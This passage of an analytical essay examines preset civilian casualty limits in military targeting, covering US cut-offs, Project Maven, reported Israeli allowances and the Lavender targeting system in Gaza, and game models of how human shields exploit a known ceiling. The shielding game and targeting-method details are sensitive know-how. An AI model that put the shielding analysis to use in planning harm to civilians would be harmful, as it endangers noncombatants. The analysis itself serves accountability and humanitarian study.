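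Dorsey claims that a strike below the cut-off may need no further steps to ensure its legality, citing a 2018 study by Scott Graham of the campaign against Islamic State. Read literally, the 2015 instruction contradicts her claim, because the question about excessive harm applies whatever the estimate. The dispute is therefore about what commanders did after a low estimate. Recordings or notes of their decisions could show whether they discussed military advantage when the estimate was eight and the cut-off was ten, or moved straight to approval. Without such records, Dorsey's account of their reasoning is plausible but untested.

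The two sides agree more than they appear to. A cut-off of one expected civilian casualty sends nearly every difficult planned strike to a senior official, which leaves little room for the anchoring that worries Dorsey. A cut-off of 30 leaves far more, because a lower commander can approve a strike with 20 expected casualties. But a low cut-off gives staff more reason to revise an estimate from one to zero, or to call a strike self-defence. Such a limit protects civilians best when the exceptions are narrow and someone checks claims that a strike qualifies for one.

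### American policy and military AI in 2026

After the 2021 investigations, the Defense Department adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and set up a centre to study civilian protection. In July 2023 it revised its law of war manual to make clear that commanders must presume people to be civilians unless the available information indicates otherwise, so they cannot treat men as combatants on the basis of age. In December 2023 it turned much of the harm-reduction plan into a standing instruction. In 2025 news organizations reported that the department, under new leadership, was moving to close the centre. Wilbanks and Chappell write in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) that senators are trying to regulate how the department develops and uses AI, but that important gaps in protection remain.

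Public documents do not make clear whether American forces still use casualty cut-offs. Defense Daily reports that commands follow a later, classified version of the Joint Chiefs' instruction, and rules of engagement for current operations are generally secret too. A command could still apply a numerical limit without calling it a casualty cut-off, or it could have kept the term and set the limit at zero.

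A large war would strain the procedure more. The Field Artillery Association's *The Emergence of Armed Drones and Today’s Collateral Damage Problem* points out that the United States has not fought one since it adopted the estimation method in the mid-2000s, and says staff probably could not spend as much time on each strike. The shortage of time would make software that estimates casualties or proposes targets in seconds more appealing.

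American forces have used AI in targeting for longer than was publicly known. Project Maven is a Pentagon program that uses computer vision to detect people and vehicles in drone footage. In *Maven's dawn*, a November 2026 investigation for the monitoring group Airwars with The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson to report that the military introduced Maven in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars of the time.

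Shabibi describes a case from the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The 2015 estimation method leaves out passing cars, and a strike called in during a raid would probably not have gone through the full procedure for planned strikes, so a cut-off of any value would have given these men little protection.

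Shabibi finds that civilian harm in Somalia increased after the military introduced Maven, and finds no evidence that the system reduced it. This counts against claims that AI had made strikes there safer, but it is weak evidence that Maven caused the increase. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and the air campaign then intensified. More strikes under looser rules could have produced more civilian deaths without any AI.

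The number of strikes that Maven aided also remains classified, so researchers cannot compare them with strikes it did not aid. A stronger study would compare civilian casualties per strike between the two groups, within the same months and districts and under the same rules of engagement. It would also need the pre-strike casualty estimates. If Maven led staff to find more targets but the estimates stayed accurate, the extra deaths would come from the larger number of attacks. If the estimates became less accurate after Maven's introduction, the system or the faster pace of work might have weakened the check on each attack.

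## Preset civilian casualty allowances in Gaza

On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel, killed up to 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israel responded with one of the deadliest bombing campaigns of this century. According to officers who took part, the Israeli military decided in advance how many civilians a strike could endanger and used software to find many more targets than in its earlier wars in Gaza. We cannot tell from the public record on Maven in Somalia how much of the effect came from extra targets and how much from worse casualty estimates, but there is testimony about both for Gaza.

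Most of the testimony comes from two investigations. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting tools during the war. For *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, Kingsley (2024) worked with a New York Times team that interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reviewed dozens of military records. The team checked the military orders with officers who knew their content. Most of the officers in both investigations are anonymous, and some may have spoken to both, so matching accounts are not necessarily independent. The British defence institute RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully check the claims unless the military opens its systems to them.

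The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny much of this testimony. In their statement *IDF Response as Sent to the Guardian*, they say their procedures require assessing the military advantage and collateral damage individually for each target.

### The reported allowances

Israeli protocols have four levels of risk to civilians, according to Kingsley. Level 0 allows no civilian deaths, level 1 up to five, level 2 up to ten and level 3 up to twenty. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers often approved a strike only after concluding that it would hurt no civilians. They sometimes accepted a risk to five civilians, and rarely to ten or more. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, an order made level 3 the standard and let mid-ranking officers use it. It also extended the list of targets from senior commanders, arms depots and rocket launchers to fighters of the lowest rank.

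| Period | Target | Civilians at risk | Who could approve | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 7 October 2023 | Any fighter, many military sites | Up to 20 per strike | Mid-ranking officers | Military order (Kingsley) |
| 8 to 10 October | All strikes in Gaza combined | Up to 500 per day | Not reported | Military order (Kingsley) |
| First week | Junior fighters | 15 per target | Not reported | Testimony of one officer (+972 Magazine) |
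| After the first week | Junior fighters | 5, later raised again | Not reported | Testimony of the same officer (+972 Magazine) |
| First weeks | Junior fighters | Up to 20 per target | No special permission needed | Testimony of another officer (+972 Magazine) |
| From 5 November | Low-ranking fighters who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry | Up to 10 per strike | Special permission for more | Military order (Kingsley) |
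| From late January 2024 | Nearly all targets except the most senior Hamas commanders | Up to 10 per strike | Mid-ranking officers for most strikes; special permission for more | Reporting, basis not stated (Kingsley) |
| Occasional | A few Hamas leaders | More than 100 per strike | Senior generals, sometimes political leaders | Testimony of four officers (Kingsley) |
| 17 October 2023 | Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander | About 300 | "The army" | Testimony of one source (+972 Magazine) |

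The military told the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October. A senior officer, speaking anonymously, explained that the leadership believed Israel faced an existential threat and also feared an invasion from Lebanon.

Officers' accounts of the civilian casualty limit for junior fighters do not match exactly. One officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., remembered a limit of 15 that fell to five after a week and then rose again. Another, A., remembered 20 for most of the time he served. Some units may have used a stricter limit than the order allowed, or one of the officers may be mistaken. Both 15 and 20 are far above the previous practice, which +972's sources said was to allow no civilian casualties for low-ranking fighters.

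The allowance rose with the rank of the targeted commander. An officer called D. told +972 that the military calculated how many civilian casualties it would accept for a brigade commander, how many for a battalion commander, and so on. American limits also varied by rank, but General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander of the campaign against Islamic State, said the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero.

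### Finding more targets

In earlier wars, Israeli officers worked through a "target bank" of hundreds of people and places that analysts had researched in advance. In this war the air force used up much of the list within days, according to 11 officers and officials who spoke to Kingsley's team. Five officers said their superiors encouraged many intelligence officers to propose a certain number of new targets each day.

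+972 Magazine reports that a program called Lavender identified many of the Israeli military's targets in Gaza. By its account, analysts trained the program on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Lavender then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled those members. The military chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets held 37,000 people. A separate program, the Gospel, marked buildings as targets.

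The sources said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90% were connected to Hamas. The military then let officers act on the list without examining the evidence behind each name. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the voice on the phone was a man's, before the check on collateral damage.

If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no such connection. But B. also said that on days without enough targets the military attacked at a lower threshold, which brought in police officers and civil defence workers. An error rate measured at one threshold is weak evidence about the people a lower one adds. For example, if the first 20,000 names were right 90% of the time, and lowering the threshold added 17,000 names that were right 60% of the time, about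 76% of the longer list would be correct.

A harm ceiling cannot detect these mistakes, because planners who believe that a civil defence worker is a fighter do not count him among the civilians at risk. The same is true of the misidentified targets in the American figures.

The IDF reject this description. They call Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of people whom officers may attack, and deny using AI to identify fighters. Their directives require an analyst to verify each target independently. Officers who spoke to the Times said that verification varied between units. Some units confirmed a target only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing, while three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military told the Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst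 who relied on Lavender alone. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the military's account with the journalists', notes that the IDF do not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

### Strikes on homes

A. told +972 Magazine that the military bombed Hamas members at home "as a first option" because it was easier to find them there. Surveillance systems could link almost every resident to a house. A program the sources called Where's Daddy? tracked people on the list and alerted an officer when one of them came home, usually at night. *Gaza: Israeli Military's Digital Tools Risk Civilian Harm* (Human Rights Watch, 2024) examines this program, Lavender, the Gospel and a tool that monitors evacuation. It concludes that Where's Daddy? and the evacuation tool apparently inform military decisions such as the choice of targets.

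A man's family is likely to be at home when he is, so an alert that he is home also suggests that civilians are present. According to United Nations figures cited by +972, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month of the war, more than half the total, belonged to 1,340 families. Strikes on homes would produce this pattern, but the figures do not show how many of the houses contained a fighter or how many deaths the planners expected.

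The duty of precaution would require planners to ask whether they could feasibly attack a suspected fighter somewhere other than his family's home. For some targets, that may not have been feasible. A fighter who spends his days in a tunnel, for example, might be visible only when he goes home. But +972's sources said that in these strikes the military routinely chose to bomb suspected fighters in family houses where no military activity was taking place. Under a limit of 20 civilian deaths, a planner does not need to look for a better time to strike, because the expected deaths of a family of eight are already within the limit.

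B.'s account suggests that the size of the limit mattered. When it fell to five, he said, attacks became very difficult because the military could not bomb a house with the whole family inside. Officers could have taken a real precaution and stayed within the limit by waiting for the family to leave, but according to B., the military raised the number instead.

Staff also lost track of targets between the alert and the attack. One source told +972 Magazine that officers had located a man at home at 8 p.m. By the time the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., he had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were in the building. Kingsley describes a November 2023 strike on a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad, seven hours after officers had last checked his location. The strike killed two women, but the money changer survived because he had left. In both cases,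 the delay made the estimate of civilian harm out of date and removed the military advantage.

In a statement, the IDF rejected "outright" the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. It did not say in the statement whether officers preferred to strike individual fighters at home.

### Unguided bombs for junior targets

Three sources told +972 Magazine that the military used only unguided bombs against junior fighters marked by Lavender, to save guided ones for more important targets. One source said the military would not attack a junior fighter in a high-rise because hitting a single floor required an expensive guided bomb. If he lived in a building with only a few floors, an unguided bomb could destroy the whole building.

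In the optimization problem from the first section, civilian deaths below the ceiling carry no penalty, but guidance kits are scarce. Suppose a guided bomb would kill four members of a household and an unguided bomb would kill nine. Both attacks pass a limit of 20, so a planner who wants to conserve kits picks the unguided bomb and accepts five more deaths to save one. Lattimer (2023), in *Assessing Israel’s Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza*, notes that critics also worried that American cut-offs obscure the duty to avoid or minimize harm below the limit.

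Saving guided bombs may still be a legitimate military consideration. An officer called E. said the military feared a second war with Hezbollah in Lebanon, and a force that ran out of guided bombs might cause more civilian harm there. A commander should still decide whether saving one guidance kit is worth five lives, but a ceiling of 20 civilian deaths allows the strike without that decision.

The published figures do not show how often Israel used unguided munitions against junior targets. American intelligence estimated in December 2023 that about 45% of the munitions the Israeli air force had used in Gaza were unguided, according to CNN. The IDF says a clear majority were guided, and that aircraft computers calculate a precise release point for the others. Both statements could be true, since 55% is a majority, but neither gives separate figures for junior and senior targets.

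A guided bomb can also be very destructive. In 2014, the military telephoned the neighbours of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior Islamic Jihad commander, and dropped a small warning projectile on his roof before bombing his house. Everyone escaped, including him. On 10 October 2023, the military dropped a guided one-ton bomb on his siblings' home without warning while he was visiting. It killed him, 20 members of his family and at least one neighbour, according to Kingsley.

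The warnings before the 2014 strike on al-Najjar saved the civilians but let him escape, so a military that wanted to kill him had a reason not to repeat them. A smaller bomb in the second strike might have reduced the harm without warning him, although nobody outside the military can say whether one would have worked. Two senior Israeli officials told the Times that the air force sometimes used one-ton bombs when a smaller munition could have killed the target. The military replied that the laws of war always govern its choice of munitions, and a senior officer said that heavy bombs were necessary to reach tunnels.

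### Estimating occupancy from phones

To apply any of these allowances, officers needed to know how many civilians were in a building. Seventeen soldiers and officials described the routine method to the Times:

1. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them the size of a few city blocks.
2. It used signals at mobile phone towers to estimate how many phones were working in each sector.
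3. It compared phone and Wi-Fi use with pre-war levels to estimate the share of residents who were still there.
4. Officers applied that share to the number of people who had lived in the target building before the war.

If half of a neighbourhood's residents had left, a house with ten pre-war residents counted as holding five people. Sources gave +972 Magazine the same account and added that the results were not always whole numbers. The military publicly confirmed part of this account in October 2023, when Brigadier General Udi Ben Muha told the Times that a system for tracking evacuation by phone was not perfect but gave officers the information they needed. The claim that officers used such data to estimate how many people were in a particular house comes from testimony.

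This method can fail even when the area total is right. In a hypothetical sector, 4,000 people lived in 100 apartment buildings before the war, 40 in each. Three-quarters have left, so the officers correctly conclude that 1,000 remain and estimate ten people per building. But the remaining families have gathered in the 20 buildings with the strongest basements, which now hold an average of 50 people each, while the other 80 are empty.

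| Buildings | Pre-war residents in each | Estimate for each | People actually in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The estimate for every building is below a ceiling of 20, even for the 20 buildings that each hold 50 people. If each building had n residents before the war, a share r of residents remain in the sector, and a share q of buildings are occupied, the estimate for each building is rn, but an occupied building holds rn/q people on average. Here the estimate is 0.25 × 40 = 10, while an occupied building holds 10 / 0.2 = 50.

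Officers strike a building because a wanted man has just entered it, and he is more likely to be where people are sheltering than in an empty block. If every target is in one of the occupied buildings, every strike endangers about 50 people, but the estimate is ten. If officers chose buildings at random, the errors would cancel out and the average strike would endanger ten people. The alert that someone has come home is evidence that the area average is too low for that building, but the formula does not use it.

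Phone and power failures cause a separate error. If half the phones in the sector lose power, the officers conclude that only 500 people remain, and the estimate drops to five per building. The strikes are then allowed even under a ceiling of five, although nobody has left. Bombing can cause these failures, so attacks can lower the estimates of harm for later strikes.

A strike on 16 November 2023 shows how large the error could be. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived in a three-storey building on the edge of Gaza City. Dozens of relatives joined them after the war began, and two surviving brothers told the Times that 52 people were inside when the bomb hit. At least 42 died, by their count. The military said it was trying to destroy a tunnel. Its estimate is not public, but most people had left the surrounding district, so the formula would have given only a handful of people.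 Phone service across Gaza had also failed several hours earlier, so a search for the residents' phones might have detected none.

The formula was very unlikely to produce a warning for this house. Its estimate cannot exceed the number of pre-war residents unless phone use in the sector rises above its pre-war level. The estimate for a building with 16 pre-war residents therefore stays below a limit of 20, even if nobody has left the district and no matter how many relatives have moved into the building.

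Officers could check for civilians more accurately by hacking a target's phone to hear who was nearby, or by tracing the phones of a building's known residents, which might take more than an hour. Seven officials and soldiers said that officers often lacked time for this, particularly for low-ranking targets. In November and December 2023, air force analysts urged colleagues to use drones to look for civilians, but little happened for at least several weeks, according to internal assessments. American special operations officers also repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the method they were using was dangerously inaccurate.

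Officers also could not learn from the results. Sources told +972 Magazine that for junior targets the military had stopped its usual check of how many people a strike had killed. Eleven officers told the Times that the military rarely tried to count the civilian dead, even when it reviewed a strike. Without those counts, an estimate of four for a house with 52 people in it could remain in the records uncorrected.

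### Gaming, a permissive limit or bad estimates

Much of the evidence suggests that the limit was permissive and that officers applied it as intended. The order of 7 October openly raised the limit and extended it to the lowest ranks. A limit of 20 civilians would allow strikes on most family homes even with an honest count. The military reportedly approved strikes on some commanders even when it expected a very high civilian toll. B. told +972 Magazine that before a strike on a battalion commander in December 2023, "we knew that we would kill over 100 civilians".

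The strike that killed the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari in the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023 supports the same reading. The monitoring group Airwars estimated that the strike killed at least 125 other people. Lattimer argues that planners must have expected hundreds of civilian casualties, because more than 110,000 registered refugees lived in the camp's 1.4 square kilometres and the bombs left at least five large craters. An Israeli spokesman said the aim was to destroy tunnels and that the collapse of nearby buildings was unavoidable. Lattimer points out that a planner who counts destroying the tunnels as a military gain must also count the people their collapse would kill. If the military already expected a toll this high, a better occupancy estimate would not have changed the decision.

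The Malaka house looks more like bad estimation. The strikes on houses that the target had left do too, since a military that wants to kill a particular man gains nothing by bombing a building without him. Officers adopted the area average because it was quick, which explains its use without assuming that anyone designed it to understate the harm.

There is less evidence of gaming. Neither investigation describes an officer who changed an estimate to get a particular strike under the limit. Staff may have had little reason to do so, since C. told +972 Magazine that when the military called off an attack, officers moved on because another 36,000 targets were waiting. But even if nobody adjusts a figure, skipping the houses with high estimates produces the regressional Goodhart effect, so the houses that officers bomb will disproportionately be ones where they undercounted civilians.

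Lowering Lavender's threshold on slow days comes closer to gaming. Nobody had learned anything new about the people it added, but their new category allowed attacks on their homes that were expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. Continuing to use the phone estimate after the November warnings is harder to classify. Officers who knew that it missed crowded buildings, and kept it because it let them strike faster, would have benefited from an error they could have reduced. That fits the earlier test for gaming, which does not depend on intent, but the testimony does not show how many of the officers who approved strikes had heard the warnings.

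The order of 5 November cut the limit for many low-ranking targets from 20 to ten, which could help investigators separate these explanations. If officers estimated honestly, strikes with estimates between 11 and 20 should mostly have stopped or gone to a superior. If they gamed the limit, they would have given similar houses estimates of ten or less even though nobody had left. Investigators would need the classified estimates, and they would have to compare houses in the same sectors, because people were still fleeing at the time, which could also have lowered the estimates.

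Israel says none of these descriptions fits its procedures. The IDF state that officers assess advantage and harm for each individual target, not by category, and do not strike when the expected harm is excessive. They also say that Hamas uses civilians as human shields, and that commanders must judge proportionality on the information they have before a strike, not on its results. The law supports that last point, but it also expects commanders to make reasonable use of the available information. The argument is therefore weaker for strikes after November by officers who knew of the warnings about the phone estimates.

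As with the American cut-off, officers can apply a preset allowance and still judge whether each strike is proportionate. A. told +972 that this did not happen and that "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist". The military could support its account by releasing records of strikes that officers refused even though the estimate was within the allowance. If officers regularly rejected attacks with 15 expected deaths because the target was only a lookout, they were weighing harm against advantage, but if they almost never did, they were treating any strike within the allowance as proportionate.

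### How total harm grows under a limit per strike

A limit on each strike does not cap the total for a campaign. If the military attacks N targets and may endanger c civilians each time, it can endanger up to N × c civilians without exceeding the limit. For the 37,000 names on Lavender's list, an allowance of 15 civilians per strike permits a total of 555,000, and an allowance of 20 permits 740,000, almost a third of Gaza's 2.3 million residents.

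The 740,000 figure is an upper limit on how many people the rule allowed strikes to put at risk. The military did not attack everyone on the list, and many strikes endangered far fewer than 20 people. By December 2024, the Gaza health ministry had counted more than 45,000 dead. Its count does not separate civilians from fighters, and Israel disputes its figures. Even so, a rule that allows that many people to be put at risk provides almost no protection in total.

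Most of the increase in permitted civilian casualties comes from the number of targets. Suppose an earlier war had 300 targets and a limit of five civilians for each, for a permitted total of 1,500. With 37,000 targets and a limit of 20, the total would be 740,000, about 490 times as large. The higher limit accounts for a factor of four and the longer target list for a factor of about 123. Lowering the limit back to five would leave a permitted total of 185,000.

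Officers could also increase the number of targets. One source told +972 Magazine that he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Each person added came with a separate allowance for civilian deaths, so a fairly junior officer could raise the total number of deaths permitted by 18,000 or more in a day without changing any rule. *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), a study for the Norwegian Refugee Council, finds that AI-assisted systems now produce targets faster than people can validate them. The ICRC warned in 2024 (quoted by Dorsey) that algorithms trained on overly permissive targeting rules would kill civilians faster and on a larger scale.

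Killing one low-ranking fighter among tens of thousands may bring very little military advantage by itself. A commander can point to the larger aim of dismantling Hamas's forces, but under Gillard's condition the commander must then also count the civilian harm from the whole campaign. A fixed allowance makes this easy to avoid, because officers can justify each strike by the aim of the war while comparing only the civilians in one house with the limit.

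Averaging casualties over the whole war does not fix the problem, because the average can look acceptable even when individual strikes far exceed any limit. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025) recounts that in December 2023 an Israeli spokesman, Jonathan Conricus, called a ratio of two civilians killed for each Hamas fighter "tremendously positive". Such a ratio can hide extreme cases in the same way as an average cost in constrained reinforcement learning.

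For two days, Israel also limited the total number of civilians that strikes could endanger each day. The order of 8 October set this limit at 500, enough for 25 strikes that each endangered the maximum of 20. Under such a limit, a strike that endangers 20 people in one house leaves less of the daily total for other strikes, even if it is within its own allowance. A planner who wants to attack as many targets as possible then has a reason to wait until a family goes out or to use a smaller bomb. Military officials described the order as a precaution. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, warned that mid-ranking officers might instead read it as a quota to fill.

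Keeping the daily limit might have changed little. The health ministry counted more than 15,000 deaths in the first two months, or about 250 a day, so a limit of 500 would probably have affected only the worst days. It would also have relied on the same estimates, which would have counted the 52 people in the Malaka house as four when a quarter of the district's residents remained.

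## Fixed "price tags" for military hardware and an opponent who learns them

The reported Israeli allowances set a number of civilians for each rank of fighter. Zając (2023), a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, proposes a similar scheme for hardware in *AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality*. Commanders would decide in advance how many civilian lives it is worth sacrificing to destroy a tank, a number Zając calls a "price tag". An autonomous weapon would then attack any tank it found if its estimate of civilian harm was within the price tag. An enemy who learned the number would know how many civilians to place beside a tank to protect it.

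### The proposal

Zając thinks different people or machines can do different parts of the proportionality judgment. Software can estimate harm, because predicting the effects of an explosion is mostly physics. Assessing the military advantage and deciding whether the harm is excessive require human understanding, but people can sometimes do both hours or days before an attack. The weapon then only has to compare its harm estimate with a stored number.

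Zając would use price tags only where simpler methods fail. In most air and naval combat there are no civilians to endanger. A commander can assess an important target, such as a rail link, individually shortly before the mission. The tags are for tanks, artillery pieces and air-defence systems that a weapon finds for itself, within a given sector and period of a conventional war. Even then, he thinks the weapon should hold fire or consult a commander if it has a reliable radio link. The tags matter most when the enemy is jamming communications or the fighting is too fast for consultation.

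The scheme relies on the idea that destroying a working tank nearly always weakens the enemy. Destroying a tank that blocks the main road of an offensive is worth more, but the weapon would lack this information, so Zając sets the additional value to zero. He expects this to make the weapon more cautious than a human would be. He also argues that soldiers already reason crudely about such targets, for example by treating a cheap missile for an expensive tank as a bargain.

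Zając adds that a human pilot who wants a strike to go ahead may deliberately underestimate the harm, while software has no such desire. This is true of software that only estimates harm, but an optimizer favours options whose harm is underestimated, even without that desire.

As safeguards, commanders and their staffs would revise the tags every few days for each sector, with help from lawyers and ethicists. Staff would load the locations of power stations, water plants and other critical sites, and the weapon would either avoid them or count damage to them as many additional deaths. Commanders would stop using the weapons if they learned that the enemy was about to surrender, and would have to allow for how poorly the weapons recognize abandoned vehicles. Zając also wants tests to show that the weapons are reliable.

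### Zając's answers to his critics

The legal scholar Marcus Wagner objects that nobody can know beforehand what destroying a radar will be worth at a particular moment. Zając agrees that nobody can know this outside the context of a particular war, but thinks a commander can often know it an hour or several hours ahead. Otherwise, he argues, nobody could fire artillery or torpedoes, which take time to reach their targets. This comparison supports setting a value shortly before an attack better than it supports a tag that stays in force for days. The case for the longer period depends on his claim that a tank keeps some minimum value throughout the conflict.

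Louise Doswald-Beck, another lawyer, holds that it is impossible to value a factory at a certain number of civilians. Zając concedes that no one can justify an exact figure such as 241, but he thinks reasonable people would agree that killing a hundred civilians to destroy a tank is nearly always excessive and that killing one usually is not. This is a fair reply to someone who denies that any bounds exist, but the weapon still needs a single number, and these bounds only place it somewhere between one and a hundred.

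Daniele Amoroso fears that price tags would reduce proportionality to arithmetic and leave out the differences between victims and the knock-on effects of damage. Zając refuses to rank civilian lives because he thinks ranking would more likely lead people to treat some groups as acceptable targets. He would handle the knock-on effects through the database of critical sites. He answers the complaint that formulas are inhuman by pointing out that doctors use them in emergency triage and health authorities used them to distribute COVID vaccines. However, military price tags differ from triage formulas because an enemy can gain by studying them.

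Zając does not consider such an enemy. He mentions human shields once, in an invented remark by a soldier who destroys a tank despite the shields around it because he foresees that this will win the battle. The remark illustrates reasoning that soldiers at this level almost never use.

### A game with a known ceiling

A simple game models how an enemy could use the number. The defender owns a tank worth V and can place civilians beside it at a cost of k each. The attacker counts the civilians, s, and strikes if s is at most the ceiling c. For simplicity, the game assumes that a strike kills everyone beside the tank.

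If the ceiling is four and the defender knows it, the defender will use either no shields or five, because four do not protect the tank and a sixth adds nothing. Five shields protect the tank completely and cost 5k, so shielding is worthwhile if V exceeds 5k. No civilian dies in either case, because the attacker strikes only unshielded tanks. But shielding leaves five people living beside a tank, where a miscount could get them killed.

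The price tag is the same for every tank. A tank parked in reserve might be worth 6k to the defender and a tank blocking the main road 20k, but five shields protect either one. Zając's rule of ignoring the additional tactical value, which he intends as a precaution, therefore gives the defender the most to gain from shielding the most important tanks. A human commander might accept more harm to clear the road. *The Paradox of Using Human Shields in War* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2014) argues that shields work only for relatively minor targets, such as an arms depot, and would not save a missile launcher that is primed to fire. Under a fixed price tag for launchers, shields would save it. A ratio rule would avoid this by letting the limit rise with the target's value, but only if the weapon could recognize that value.

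Several tanks can also share the same shields. Suppose three tanks are worth 2k each, too little to justify shielding them separately. If the defender parks all three around a house with five people inside, and the attacker applies the ceiling of four to each tank, those five people protect tanks worth 6k in total. But if one bomb would destroy all three and the software adds their tags together, the limit rises to 12, and the defender needs 13 shields, which cost more than the tanks are worth. Following another writer, Zając suggests that software could make this kind of adjustment by taking account of whether tanks appear alone or in concentrations.

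### A secret ceiling

The attacker could instead keep the ceiling secret and draw a new one for each tank, with every whole number from 0 to 8 equally likely. The average is still four. The defender knows the range but not the draw. With s shields, the tank is safe if the draw is below s, which has a probability of s/9 for up to nine shields. Five shields now protect the tank with probability 5/9. The defender's expected gain from shielding is

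V × s/9 − ks = s(V/9 − k)

Each additional shield is worth V/9 and costs k, so the best choice is no shields if V is below 9k and nine if V is above it.

The secret ceiling therefore ends shielding for tanks worth between 5k and 9k, but raises the number of shields from five to nine for tanks worth more. It can reduce or increase the total, depending on the mix of targets. If tank values are spread evenly between zero and 10k, the average falls from 2.5 shields per tank to 0.9. If they are spread evenly between zero and 20k, it rises from 3.75 to 4.95. The two policies give the same average when values are spread evenly between zero and 14k.

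No shields die in this version either, because the defender places either none or enough to rule out a strike. But shields can die if the defender cannot find nine people. If only five are within reach and the tank is worth more than 9k, the defender places all five and the attacker strikes with probability 4/9, for an average of 2.2 deaths per tank. Under a known ceiling of four, the attacker would have spared those five people.

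### Raising the ceiling or discounting shields

An attacker frustrated by shields might double the known ceiling to eight. The opponent then needs nine shields to stop an attack, and they are worth placing if V exceeds 9k. The attacker could instead keep the ceiling at four and count each shield as half a civilian. The opponent would still need nine shields, which count as 4.5, because eight count as only four and do not exceed the ceiling.

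| Value of the tank | Known ceiling of 4 | Secret ceiling, 0 to 8 | Known ceiling of 8 | Known ceiling of 4, shields count half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5k | 0 shields | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5k to 9k | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 9k | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The last three policies have the same effect on the defender. The secret ceiling deters shielding because the attacker might draw a high number, not because the number is secret. If the attacker drew evenly from 0 to 4, five shields would always be enough, and the defender would place them for every tank worth more than 5k, just as with a known ceiling of four.

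The policies differ for civilians who are near a tank for reasons other than shielding. If a tank stops outside the home of a family of five, the attacker does not strike under a known ceiling of four, strikes under a known ceiling of eight, and strikes with probability 4/9 under the secret ceiling. The best argument for the random ceiling is that it deters as much shielding as a known ceiling of eight, with an average of only four. No way of drawing the ceiling with a lower average could deter shielding for every tank worth less than 9k.

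Counting shields as half would do even better only if the attacker knew who was a shield. The family would then still count as five, and the attacker would hold fire. But a drone sees five people and a tank. If the software labels the family as shields, they count as 2.5 and the strike goes ahead. Lawyers dispute whether any such discount is legal. *Human shields in modern armed conflicts* (Rubinstein, 2011) argues for what its subtitle calls a "proportionate proportionality".

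Raising the ceiling also won't deter a defender from using human shields until the defender hears of the change and believes it. If the attacker quietly raises the ceiling from four to eight, a defender who still thinks it is four will place five shields, and the attacker will kill all five.

In a city, the higher limit may only lead the defender to park the tank beside a larger building. The defender usually moves the tank to the civilians rather than the civilians to the tank, and parking outside a house with nine residents may be no harder than parking outside one with five.

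### How the results compare with published models

Humphreys (2026) analyses a richer game in *Human shields*, a set of slides on work in progress. Rebels choose what share of their fighters to hide among civilians, and the state chooses how much force to use in populated areas. The more fighters hide there, the more the state gains by attacking. It attacks once the hidden share exceeds a threshold, which equals the state's cost of using force divided by that force's effectiveness at killing fighters. With a cost of 0.3 and an effectiveness of 0.6, the threshold is one half.

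If the rebels know the threshold, they hide exactly that share and the state does not attack. This matches the simple game with a known ceiling, although Humphreys sets the limit on hidden fighters rather than nearby civilians. In both games, the weaker side uses all the protection its opponent's restraint offers, and nobody in the populated area dies.

In Humphreys' model, violence occurs when the rebels and the public are unsure how much the state minds killing civilians. The states that mind least attack, which reveals how little they mind, while more moderate states hold fire and remain hard to tell apart. In the simple game, uncertainty alone did not produce deaths, because the even draw led the defender to choose either no civilians or nine. Deaths occurred only when the defender was short of civilians. Humphreys' result also depends on its assumptions. If each increase in force burdens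 the state more than the one before, some violence occurs even with full information.

He also considers a state that starts to face milder consequences for civilian deaths, which is much like a state that raises its ceiling. He conjectures that with full information, rebels will hide fewer fighters among civilians and there will still be no violence. Without full information, he expects more violence.

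Bar-Gill and Blum (2019) use formal models to study how the same rule affects investment in defences such as Israel's Iron Dome missile interceptors. They caution that applying proportionality too restrictively could sometimes discourage such investment and leave people worse off overall. Their models do not cover human shields, but they support the point that a limit changes what the parties do before anyone fires, so it cannot be judged by deaths per strike alone.

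### What the simple game leaves out

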